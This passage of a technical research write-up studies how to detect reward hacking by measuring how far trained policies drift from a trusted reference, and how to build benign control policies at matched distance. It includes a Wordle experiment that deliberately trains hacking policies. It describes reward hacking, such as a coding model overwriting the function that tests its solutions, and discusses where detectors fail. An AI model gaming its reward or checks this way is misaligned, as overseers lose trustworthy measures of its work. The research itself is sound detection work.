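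The detectors ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. One measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. The other was the Hellinger distance, calculated here as half the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Both stay finite even when the trusted policy gives an action zero probability. A policy's final score was either the mean distance over its runs or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

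| Task and flaw in the proxy | Acceptable / problematic policies | AUC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUC, mean Hellinger | AUC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 3 / 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed monitored only near the ramp | 7 / 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 16 / 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 / 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
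| Epidemic, political cost left out | 7 / 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, little or no better than guessing. The best detector for each task scored between 71% and 89%, but choosing it required the labels.

Pan and colleagues did not match the acceptable and problematic policies on distance, and they did not report the distances. The AUC still allows a partial comparison, because each policy's score is its distance from the trusted policy. In the bottleneck task, the problematic policy was farther from the trusted one than the acceptable policy was in 24 of 27 pairs. The high AUC may therefore reflect only how far the policies moved. It is also based on only three acceptable policies.

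In the epidemic task, the problematic policy had the larger mean Jensen–Shannon divergence in only 19 of 42 pairs. The acceptable policies had moved about as far as the problematic ones, so mean distance was useless for detecting the problematic ones. These pairs are the closest thing in Polynomaly to a matched comparison, although they were not designed as one.

The range of the Hellinger distance did much better on the same task, ordering 37 of 42 pairs correctly. The larger epidemic policy differed from the smaller one mainly by imposing restrictions sooner, and a range might pick up a short period of strong disagreement that a mean dilutes. But the result could be due to chance. If the labels were unrelated to the range, a separation this strong in either direction would occur about 2% of the time, and the table has 15 results.

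Model size could also explain the successes. The researchers chose smaller trusted policies because smaller models tended not to hack. The problematic policies were therefore probably larger, and a detector could have been responding to differences that come with size.

### True reward at increasing distance

Distance and harm can also be compared within a single training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for language models trained from human feedback in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Normally, people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. To avoid the cost of collecting human judgments, the researchers replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its "gold" score as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices as proxies.

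They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d = √KL, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and the initial policy scores zero. In both cases, the gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

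The formulas also show how far past the peak a policy remains better than the initial one. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. An alarm set at the peak would therefore flag many policies that are worse than an earlier checkpoint but still better than the initial model.

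*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences between answers replaced the gold score.

The position of the peak depends on the proxy, so no single distance marks the start of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes the amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain at a KL divergence of K is at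 most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 0.01, the second term is 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. A policy at 8 nats has therefore moved farther than the smaller dataset can support, but not farther than the larger one can. The formula only limits how much a policy can gain and does not show that moving farther will make it worse. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

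The σ√(2K) part of the limit also applies to losses, because the proof still works with the sign of the reward reversed. A policy at a given distance could therefore have gained or lost up to the same amount.

### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats. If an evaluator matches a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a best-of-n policy at the same KL, the best-of-n policy has usually gone further through the rise and fall of the gold score.

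They point out that some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and increase KL without raising either score. Benign drift is one such change. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL. A benign control made by adding random changes could therefore match a hacking policy's distance without comparable optimisation.

Policies trained by the same method can also differ in how much the proxy score exaggerates their quality at a given KL. Training runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at the same KL than runs without one, but no higher gold score. This result may depend on the training settings.

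The proxy score was a better basis than KL for comparing the two methods, though still an imperfect one. Reinforcement learning at first showed a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than the other method, but then reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues' study did not test an alarm, and its closest equivalent to a group of benign policies is the checkpoints before the peak. KL rose steadily during reinforcement learning, so these checkpoints are always closer to the initial policy than the later ones in the same run. Distance would separate the two groups perfectly, but the number of training steps would too.

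### Actions and the situations they lead to

All the measures so far are computed from action probabilities, and small differences in these can lead to very different situations. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a room it cannot leave under the reference policy, and a 2% chance under the new policy. The KL divergence per step is only 0.04 nats, but after 100 steps the robot is stuck in the room in 87% of runs, compared with 10% under the reference policy.

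Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}],

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the bracket after the 1 equals 1 if the policy is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. It is roughly the share of time the policy spends in each situation taking each action. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

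They also prove a result that combines distance with the gain on the proxy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let P be the gain in proxy reward and G the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

G ≥ (1/r)[P − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8 and P = 2, a divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least one standard deviation. Above about 11, the guarantee disappears, but the policy may still have improved. A small distance can therefore show that a policy is safe, while a large distance settles nothing. Using the formula also requires enough measurements of the true reward to estimate r.

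Laidlaw and colleagues tested these distances as penalties during training. In the glucose simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. A chi-square penalty on action probabilities gave −74,800, and the same kind of penalty on occupancy measures gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. These are medians of five runs, each at the best penalty strength tested.

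The results show that limiting distance between visited situations can constrain training better than limiting distance between actions. They don't show that it would also detect exploits better, because the comparisons were with the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and nobody tested whether a distance threshold would also flag harmless policies that had moved as far. For ordinary chatbots that give one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of distance are the same.

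The effect of a distance penalty also depends on the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that a KL penalty can produce a good language model if the reference policy already performs well enough, and they study tasks where no such policy is available. If the reference policy is poor, a policy may have to move far from it to become good, and an alarm based on distance would flag that improvement.

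### Outliers inside a reward model

Another option is to measure the distance between answers inside a reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that turns each answer into a list of numbers. They trained it to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They then measured how far each new answer lay from the answers of the model before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance:

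D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Here, s is the list of numbers for the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier answers. The formula measures distance relative to the variation among the earlier answers. If two independent numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an answer 5 units from the mean on only the first has D² = 25, while one 5 units away on only the second has D² = 0.25.

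If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution (not to be confused with the chi-square divergence), which gives the probability of a D² at least as large as a given answer's. The method flags answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and uses the share of flagged answers to measure how severely the policy is hacking. With two numbers per answer, the 1% threshold is D² = 9.2, so the method would flag the first answer in the example but not the second.

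Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers had much larger distances than normal answers from the same trained models. With a standard reward model as the proxy, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

The benign group included answers from before reinforcement learning and later answers that GPT-4 had not identified as hacked. GPT-4 looked for known patterns, including excessive caution, answers that missed the question, and long or repetitive text. The later benign answers stayed close to the earlier ones, so they were not matched to the hacked answers on distance. A very unusual but excellent answer would be a harder test. GPT-4's labels also mark suspicious kinds of answer and do not measure a loss on the true goal.

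Miao and colleagues found that the choice of space and measure matters. In a standard reward model, outliers were not reliably hacked answers. Within InfoRM, hacked and non-hacked answers overlapped heavily under straight-line distance, and a measure based on the angle between answers did not separate them either. A reward model that discards harmless differences in style might also raise fewer false alarms on benign drift, but testing this would require distant benign answers.

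*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what has changed in the policy rather than how far it has moved. Its method learns a score for each answer that reflects log[π/π₀], the log ratio that KL averages into a single number, and then divides that score into separate features of the text. The researchers look for features that raise the score and are more than two standard deviations stronger in a small set of known hacked answers than in answers in general.

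The resulting detectors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy score. The known hacked answers provide outside information about what counts as hacking, which distance alone does not. But the general population was again not matched on distance, so some of the selected features may just be common in answers that training has made much more likely. Ruling this out would require harmless answers with equally large log ratios.

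## How is a benign control built, and why might none exist?

Training may not produce a benign policy that has moved as far from the reference policy as the hacking policy has, so the evaluator usually has to build one. Statisticians face a similar problem in observational studies, which compare treated and untreated people without random assignment.

### Calipers and common support

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1985), in *Constructing a Control Group Using Multivariate Matched Sampling Methods*, looked for a control group for 221 Danish children whose mothers had taken barbiturates during pregnancy. They had 7,027 unexposed children to choose from and 20 background variables to match on, such as the mother's age and education. Even with only two categories per variable, there are about a million possible combinations. A form of exact matching left 95 of the exposed children (43%) without a match.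 Dropping those children could bias the result, because they differed systematically from the others.

The usual solution is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives the treatment, given the background variables. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) show in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that adjusting for this score is enough to remove the bias due to all of those variables.

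Two children rarely have exactly the same score, so the 1985 procedure accepts partners whose scores differ by less than a set amount, called a caliper. The caliper was 0.25 standard deviations, with the score expressed as log odds. Among the unexposed children within the caliper, the procedure picks the one most similar on the individual variables. A wider caliper makes partners easier to find but leaves more bias. According to earlier calculations that Rosenbaum and Rubin used, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations would remove 98% of the bias in a variable, and one of 0.6 would remove 86%.

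Three of the exposed children had scores more extreme than those of any unexposed child. They fall outside what statisticians call the common support, the range of scores where both groups have members, so they have no close matches. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, suggest discarding everyone whose estimated propensity score is below 0.1 or above 0.9. This makes the estimate more precise, but it then describes only the people who remain.

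Behavioural distance is a weaker basis for matching than a propensity score, because no theorem guarantees that two policies at the same distance are alike in other respects. An evaluator may also have only one hacking policy, and discarding it would end the test. But unlike epidemiologists, who must choose among existing people, evaluators can train new controls.

### The matching procedure

1. Confirm by direct measurement that the policy is hacking, and choose a distance measure.
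2. Choose a family of candidate controls whose distance the evaluator can adjust.
3. Set a tolerance for the match.
4. Set a test of benignity on the true goal.
5. Search the family for a candidate that meets both conditions.
6. Compare that candidate with the hacking policy on measures that played no part in the search.
7. Report the whole search, including the candidates that failed.

The evaluator should finish the search before calculating the diagnostic for any candidate, because otherwise they would be tempted to keep searching until the diagnostic looks good or bad. Rubin (2001) makes the same separation in observational studies, where researchers can complete and evaluate this part of the design before they have any outcome data.

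The choice of distance measure can decide which of two policies counts as farther away. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on one reward at a time and measured how far each reward moved them. Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for correct mathematics gave a KL divergence of 0.29 nats per token, while rewarding it for any answer under 200 tokens gave 3.47, 12 times as much. But a model trained for brevity may stop after nine tokens, while one trained for correctness writes hundreds. At these rates, a nine-token answer would total 31 nats and a 300-token answer 87, so the model trained for correctness would have moved farther per answer.

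Columbia Public Health's *Propensity Score Analysis* advises setting the caliper in advance, and warns that a narrow one means discarding subjects while a wide one pairs people who are not really comparable. In the Wordle experiment, a control qualified if the variance of its importance weights was between half and twice that of the hacking policy. The rule of 0.25 standard deviations can't be applied to a single hacking policy, because one policy has no spread of scores. The evaluator could instead measure how much the diagnostic changes with the distance between benign policies, and choose a tolerance within which it hardly changes.

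The test of whether a control is benign should use the same measure of the true goal that exposed the hacking. In the Wordle experiment, a control first had to solve at least 85% as many games as the trusted policy. The trusted policy solved 58.0%, so the threshold was 49.3%. One of the hacking policies solved 64.5% and would have passed, because its loss appeared only in a score that also rewarded solving games quickly. The author therefore checked the final control on that score as well.

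A long search also makes it more likely that a harmful policy will pass the benignity test by chance. If the evaluator tries 20 slightly harmful policies on a small set of tasks, one may pass this way. Retesting the chosen control on new tasks guards against this.

### Checking a match on other measures

Rosenbaum and Rubin compared their groups on 230 quantities, including squares and products of the background variables. Before matching, the largest difference was 78% of a standard deviation. Matching on the propensity score alone reduced it to 49%, and the caliper procedure reduced it to 27%.

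A simulation by Li and colleagues shows that one measure of the distance between policies can largely miss a shift to hacking. The reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The hacking policy moves 5% of its outputs to a new cluster 6 standard deviations away. The KL divergence is 0.70 nats with the hacking policy first, but 0.05 nats with the reference policy first.

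A benign policy that shifts all its outputs by 1.19 standard deviations matches the hacking policy's KL divergence of 0.70 with the new policy first. With the reference policy first, the benign policy's divergence is still 0.70, which is 14 times the hacking policy's. The mean squared importance weight is about 4 for the benign policy and about 11 trillion for the hacking policy. Any diagnostic sensitive to very large weights would separate this "matched" pair, even if it had nothing to do with hacking.

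Policies matched on the variance of their weights need a check on the mean weight too.

The search for a benign control can fail in two ways. A candidate may stay too close to the reference policy, in which case more training or another family may help. Or it may move far enough but become harmful, which means that this way of moving the policy damages it before it reaches the required distance. In the Wordle experiment, the author searched only one family and found no benign match for two of the three hacking policies. If a study tests only the hacking policies that have matches, its result may not apply to the more extreme ones.

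### Families of control policies

The easiest way to make a control is to change the sampling temperature T of an existing benign policy, which requires no training and lets the evaluator adjust the distance finely. The new probabilities are proportional to π(a)^(1/T), so a temperature above 1 makes them more equal, and one below 1 shifts more probability to the most likely actions. But changing the temperature never changes how actions rank by probability within a situation. If a loop is more likely than recursion under the benign policy, it stays more likely at any temperature. A hacking policy usually changes which actions are most likely, so a diagnostic that responds to any such change would separate it from the control.

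Another option is to repeat the original training with a different random seed or other settings. The drifted policy in the Wordle experiment was trained on the same reward as the trusted policy, but with a new seed, a slightly higher temperature and twice the KL penalty. This control has a training history much like the trusted policy's, but nothing in its training pushes it far from that policy. Its ESS share was 0.64, so the effective sample size was still more than half the number of logged games.

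A control trained on a sound reward has a history closer to the hacking policy's, because both policies have learned to raise a score. The evaluator can save checkpoints and choose the one at the required distance, but training on the sound reward may not move the model that far. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models for 300 steps on each reward, in mathematics and in programming. The exploitable rewards favored brevity, negative answers, fast programs, or programs that exit almost at once. In every comparison, the exploitable reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, measured in KL per token.

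The smallest of these gaps was for the 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, where the reward for negative answers gave a KL divergence of 1.46 nats per token and the correctness run paired with it gave 0.52. Another correctness run, paired with the brevity reward, gave 1.01. If the tolerance is a factor of two, only the second correctness run matches the model trained on negative answers. Li and colleagues use the distances to choose the reward that moves the model least, which they treat as the one to trust, and were not looking for matched controls.

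A policy can also move by imitating an honest expert. In the Wordle experiment, a model trained on 24,000 more examples from a scripted player that tried to solve the game improved greatly on the true goal, and its ESS share fell to 0.03. The hacking policies had also learned from scripted players, so this control matches them in training method. However, the model had already learned from the same honest player, and most of the words it came to favor were also plausible under the trusted policy, so an expert with a different style would be a harder test.

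Finally, an evaluator can mix a distant benign policy with the reference policy. At the start of each episode, the mixture follows the benign policy with probability λ and the reference policy otherwise. If an episode's weight under the benign policy is w, its weight under the mixture is

1 − λ + λw.

The variance of the mixture's weights is therefore λ² times that of the benign policy's weights. If the variance is 1,600 for the benign policy and 400 for the hacking policy, λ = 0.5 matches them exactly. The mixture's true score is the weighted average of the benign and reference policies' scores, so the mixture is benign if both policies are. But mixing can only reduce the distance from the reference, so the evaluator needs a benign policy that is at least as far away as the hacking policy. Half of the mixture's episodes in this example also come from the unchanged reference policy, whereas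 the hacking policy may behave differently in every episode.

### What else could be matched?

An alarm might also have an explanation other than distance. The diagnostic might respond to any policy whose proxy score has risen, in which case the control needs a similar gain on the proxy. *iADD* (2026), a study of image-generating models, makes this kind of comparison for another purpose. It compares training methods by the diversity of their images at the same reward, and by their reward at the same diversity.

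The Wordle experiment contains a pair that is nearly matched in this way, although the author did not select it for that purpose. Both started from a proxy score of about 0.39. The model that imitated the honest player reached 0.516, and one of the hacking policies reached 0.527. On the true goal, the imitating model scored 0.527 and the hacking policy scored 0.207. The two were not matched on distance, since the hacking policy's ESS share rounded to 0.00.

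Matching the amount of training is easy, but the policies can then stop matching on distance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, policies trained for the same number of steps ended up at very different distances. An evaluator could also train a policy on a random reward for the same number of steps, but would still have to check how far the policy moved and whether it remained benign.

Output length is another candidate for matching, since a diagnostic may only be detecting short answers. When Li and colleagues trained the same models on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the models ended up writing about nine tokens, just enough for a bare guess in the required format. A control matched on length would have to solve the problems in about nine tokens, without showing any working. Few policies could do that, and matching on length would also remove the main visible sign of the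 exploit.

This is the general danger of matching on too much. Suppose a diagnostic counts how often a coding model opens the answer file, which is how the exploit works. If the control has to open the file equally often, the diagnostic cannot separate the two policies. Rosenbaum and Rubin cite a separate paper by Rosenbaum on the consequences of adjusting for a variable that the treatment has affected. A policy's distance is partly a result of the exploit, whereas the background variables in the barbiturate study mostly describe the mother and the pregnancy.

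It is still reasonable to match on distance when testing whether a diagnostic adds anything to distance, but this can't show whether distance itself would help detect hacking among the policies that training usually produces. If the evaluator matched every action probability in every situation, the control would be the same policy as the hacking one, with the same true score. The two policies therefore have to behave differently in some way, and the evaluator has to decide which differences count as evidence of hacking.

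### An example with no match

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A reference policy chooses among five actions. Three are good and have a probability of 0.3 each. An exploit has a probability of 0.001, and an action that fails has the remaining 0.099. The hacking policy uses the exploit with probability 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among the remaining actions in their original proportions. Nearly all of its mean squared weight comes from the exploit, which contributes 0.9²/0.001 = 810.

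A benign control must choose good actions at least 90% of the time, as the reference policy does. The control farthest from the reference policy puts 0.9 of its probability on one good action, which contributes 0.9²/0.3 = 2.7. The remaining 0.1 goes on the exploit, which adds the most because it is the rarest action, and contributes 0.1²/0.001 = 10. The highest possible total is therefore 12.7.

| Policy | Good actions | Mean squared weight | KL (nats) |
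|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking policy | 9% | 810 | 5.9 |
| Always the same good action | 100% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| One good action 90%, exploit 10% | 90% | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| Reference policy at infinite temperature | 60% | 40.8 | 1.0 |
| Mostly a new good action, as rare as the exploit | 99% | 810 | 5.9 |

With a tolerance of a factor of two, a control would need a mean squared weight of at least 405. Every benign policy in the first version of the example falls far short of that, and the one with the highest value uses the exploit in a tenth of cases. Measuring distance with KL instead reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it. Raising the temperature also fails, because even completely random choices reach only 40.8, and 40% of them are bad.

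The last row of the table adds a fourth good action to the example. The reference policy gives it a probability of 0.001, taken from the failing action. A policy that chooses this action 90% of the time has exactly the same mean squared weight and KL divergence as the hacking policy, and it almost always does well. With the same tolerance, the new action could have any reference probability between about 0.0005 and 0.002, so it need not be exactly as rare as the exploit.

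If a policy takes only good actions, its mean squared weight lies between 1/G and 1/q, where G is the total probability that the reference policy gives to good actions and q is its probability for the rarest good action. In the original example, these limits are 1.1 and 3.3, and the new action raises the upper limit to 1,000. Similarly, the policy's KL divergence is at most −log q, because a policy that always takes one action has a KL divergence of minus the logarithm of that action's reference probability, as Li and colleagues note.

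The evaluator could instead bring the hacking policy closer to the reference policy by mixing the two. To match the control that always takes the same good action, the hacking policy could supply only about 5% of the choices, so the mixture would use the exploit about 5% of the time instead of 90%. This has the same drawback as discarding people outside the common support, because the test would then evaluate a much milder hacking policy.

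### Rare good behaviour

Longer episodes give a policy more ways to move far from the reference policy while staying benign. Suppose an episode has six independent choices like the one in the original example. A policy that always takes the same good action, which the reference policy takes 30% of the time, has a mean squared weight of (1/0.3)⁶, or about 1,370. A policy that uses the exploit 90% of the time at one step and otherwise follows the reference has a mean squared weight of 810, which is within a factor of two. None of the benign policy's individual actions is unlikely under the reference policy, but the reference policy takes that action six times in a row in only 0.07% of episodes.

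Such a control matches the whole episode but not the individual steps. The largest ratio between the new and old probabilities at a single step is 3.3 for the benign policy and 900 for the hacking one. A diagnostic based on individual steps would separate them easily, but the evaluator would not know whether the diagnostic had detected an exploit or just an unusual action. To match the steps as well, the control needs a good action that the reference policy almost never takes.

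If training gave a coding model a new capability, such as reliably writing an efficient algorithm it almost never wrote before, its output probabilities could change as much as if it had learned to open the answer file. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the difference between the two directions of KL divergence reveals a new cluster of outputs even when the other outputs have drifted moderately. But a cluster of excellent new answers would give the same result as a cluster of exploits.

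Li and colleagues' rule of trusting the reward that moves the model least depends on the exploit being rarer than the good behaviour. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and uses an exploit once in 10. A policy that always solves the problem the same way has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the original model, while one that always uses the exploit can have as little as 2.3. The rule would then select the wrong reward. Li and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that a small KL divergence does not guarantee agreement with the true goal.

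The quality of the reference policy affects which controls are available. If only 1% of its actions are good, every policy that takes only good actions has a mean squared weight of at least 100, so distant benign policies are easy to find once training succeeds. But if the reference policy already does well in most of the possible ways, a distant benign policy may not exist.

In the five-action example, the calculation covers every possible policy, so it proves that no match exists. For a language model, the evaluator can search only a few families of policies, and a failed search may mean only that none of them contained the rare good behaviour a match would require.

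## What happened when a hacking policy met a benign control at similar distance?

Jules Roussel searched for benign matches in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a single-seed study posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, the game marks each letter green if it is in the right position, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it is not in the word. Roussel allowed only 156 words, few enough to calculate the exact probability of every guess and therefore exact importance weights.

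The post links to a public code repository and lists Roussel's failed predictions along with the successful ones. It had no comments as of 13 August 2026, and there seems to be no independent replication.

### Building and checking the policies

All the policies are versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model from the GSM8K experiment. It solved too few games to learn Wordle by reinforcement learning alone, so Roussel first trained it on 24,000 examples from a scripted player that favours words consistent with the tiles so far. Every other policy was built from the resulting model. Roussel made the reference policy by training that model with 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, each with eight games on one secret word. The reward was mainly for solving the game.

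Roussel measured the true goal with "graded truth", a score that gives more credit for solving a game in fewer turns.

Before training on a proxy, Roussel checked that it was a reasonable score. The reference policy and a player that guessed at random played the same 150 secret words. The proxy passed only if the reference policy scored at least 1.5 times as much as the random player and the proxy's correlation with graded truth was at least 0.30.

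| Proxy | Reference score ÷ random score | Correlation with graded truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth twice as much as yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Green and yellow worth the same | 1.91 | 0.72 | Pass |
| Yellow worth more than green ("yellow-heavy") | 1.72 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Only yellow counts | 0.79 | −0.16 | Fail |

The yellow-heavy proxy is flawed because it rewards a player for finding letters and leaving them in the wrong place. Good players still score well on it, so a developer could plausibly have chosen it.

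After training, Roussel ran each policy on 200 games. A policy counted as hacking if its proxy score was higher than the starting model's and its graded truth was lower. This check compares each policy with the starting model, but the experiment measures distance from the reference policy.

### Seven runs without a hacking policy

Roussel first tried to produce a hacking policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and made the proxy easier to exploit as the runs went on. In the later runs, the reward was the sum of the tile scores over all turns instead of their average, so longer games could get a higher reward.

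| Run | Proxy | Score for a game | KL penalty | Solve rate | Graded truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green worth double | Average | 0.05 | not given | not given |
| 2 | Green worth double | Average | 0.01 | not given | not given |
| 3 | Equal | Average | 0.01 | 0.575 → 0.665 | not given |
| 4 | Yellow-heavy | Average | 0.01 | 0.575 → 0.680 | not given |
| 5 | Green worth double | Sum | 0.01 | 0.575 → 0.635 | 0.269 → 0.308 |
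| 6 | Yellow-heavy | Sum | 0.01 | 0.605 → 0.580 | 0.297 → 0.287 |
| 7 | Yellow-heavy | Sum | none | 0.605 → 0.605 | 0.297 → 0.278 |

The starting values change after run 5 because Roussel changed the evaluation games. In runs 6 and 7, graded truth fell slightly and the proxy score also fell, so neither policy met the definition of hacking.

Cheating added little reward in the early runs. Roussel calculated that a player could gain only 0.03 to 0.04 by choosing guesses for their tiles when the reward was an average. When the reward was a sum and used the yellow-heavy proxy, a player who dragged out the game could get 3.2 to 3.4, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. The starting model's games already showed this pattern, with an average reward of about 1.06 for two-turn games and about 2.00 for six-turn games. Roussel therefore expected run 6 to produce hacking.

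The average game in run 6 lengthened to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns between rounds 60 and 80, before falling to 3.75 by round 100. Roussel interprets this as hacking that appeared during training and then disappeared. But the three averages match totals of 43, 48 and 30 turns over eight games, so each may come from a single round on one secret word. A few hard words followed by an easy one would produce the same pattern.

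The seven failures don't show that reinforcement learning rarely leads to hacking. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B, a model about eight times as large, was rewarded for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do so in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 steps, without instructions or examples. This exploit is much simpler than prolonging a word game with well-chosen guesses.

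### Hacking policies made by imitation

Roussel next tried selection. The starting model played 12 games on each of 120 words, and Roussel trained it on the three games per word with the highest total yellow-heavy scores. The resulting policy's proxy score fell from 0.391 to 0.365 and its graded truth from 0.253 to 0.172, so it had degraded rather than learned to hack.

A scripted cheat finally worked. It used only the tiles a normal player sees and chose guesses by their expected yellow-heavy score. It also avoided words that might be the answer, because solving the game would end it. The first model trained on its guesses learned to avoid solving but not to collect yellow tiles, and its proxy score of 0.409 was 0.002 below the requirement. The penalty for a possible answer was 0.3, while the scores of other guesses often differed by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the cheat only weakly favored the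 better ones. Roussel then made the cheat choose its best guess more consistently.

Training on 16,000 examples from this version produced the first hacking policy, HF, and training on 4,000 produced a milder one, HF-lite. Both played very poorly. To make a subtler hacking policy, Roussel wrote a teacher that cheats in the early turns and then tries to solve the game.

| Policy | Teacher's behaviour | Solve rate | Graded truth | Proxy score |
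|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Plays honestly | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| Reference policy | Further reinforcement learning | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.396 |
| HF | Cheats throughout | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.521 |
| HF-lite | Cheats throughout, fewer examples | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.442 |
| HL3 | Cheats for five turns | 0.520 | 0.141 | 0.522 |
| HL5 | Cheats for about four and a half turns | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 |

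The rows come from more than one evaluation, so small differences between them may mean little. The half turn for HL5 means that its teacher's choice at the boundary was an even mixture of cheating and solving.

An earlier policy, HL, copied a teacher that cheated for exactly four turns. It seemed to be the subtle hacking policy Roussel wanted, with a solve rate of 0.767, a higher proxy score and a loss of 0.051 in graded truth. Roussel then found that the evaluation used the same random number generator to pick the secret words and the guesses, so two policies that took different numbers of turns were given different words from then on. Roussel fixed this and retrained HL, whose weights had not been saved because a storage drive was full. Two new runs of the same recipe changed graded truth by −0.002 and +0.002, so Roussel withdrew the claim that HL was hacking and attributed the first result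 to chance.

HL5 replaced it. Compared with the starting model, HL5 solved 23 more of the 200 games but took longer, averaging 5.35 turns instead of 5.01. If unsolved games earn nothing, the average credit for a solved game fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Someone who cared only about solving would call HL5 an improvement, so its label depends on how much speed matters.

The evidence that HL5 lost anything is also weaker than for the other hacking policies. Its graded truth fell by 0.038, which is less than the loss that vanished when Roussel repeated HL. It did worse than the starting model on 35% of the secret words and better on about 36%, but its losses were larger than its gains. Roussel gives no standard error. If unsolved games earn nothing and the two policies' results are independent, the published figures imply a standard error of at least 0.02, so the loss is less than two standard errors.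 Using the same secret words for both policies should make the estimate somewhat more precise.

An accidental rerun of HL5 gave identical results because it repeated the same computation, so it was not a new test. The neighbouring recipes offer better support. Cheating for four turns left graded truth unchanged and cheating for five lowered it by 0.119, so a small loss in between is plausible.

### Effective sample size as an alarm

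Roussel then recorded 2,000 games played by the reference policy, with a random word replacing its choice 15% of the time. This gave every word a probability of at least about 0.001 (0.15/156), which kept the importance weights finite. Roussel decided in advance to trust an estimate of a policy's score from these games only if the ESS share was at least 0.05.

The last column of the next table, %floor, is the share of a policy's guesses that had only about that minimum probability under the logging policy. Run 6 is the one trained on the proxy.

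| Policy | Proxy score when run | Estimate from the log | ESS share | Largest weight | %floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the proxy, not hacking | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 28.9 | 0.02 |
| Degraded | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 41.9 | 0.12 |
| Improved | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 168.7 | 0.01 |
| HL (retracted) | 0.563 | 0.504 | 0.00 | 15.3 | 0.12 |
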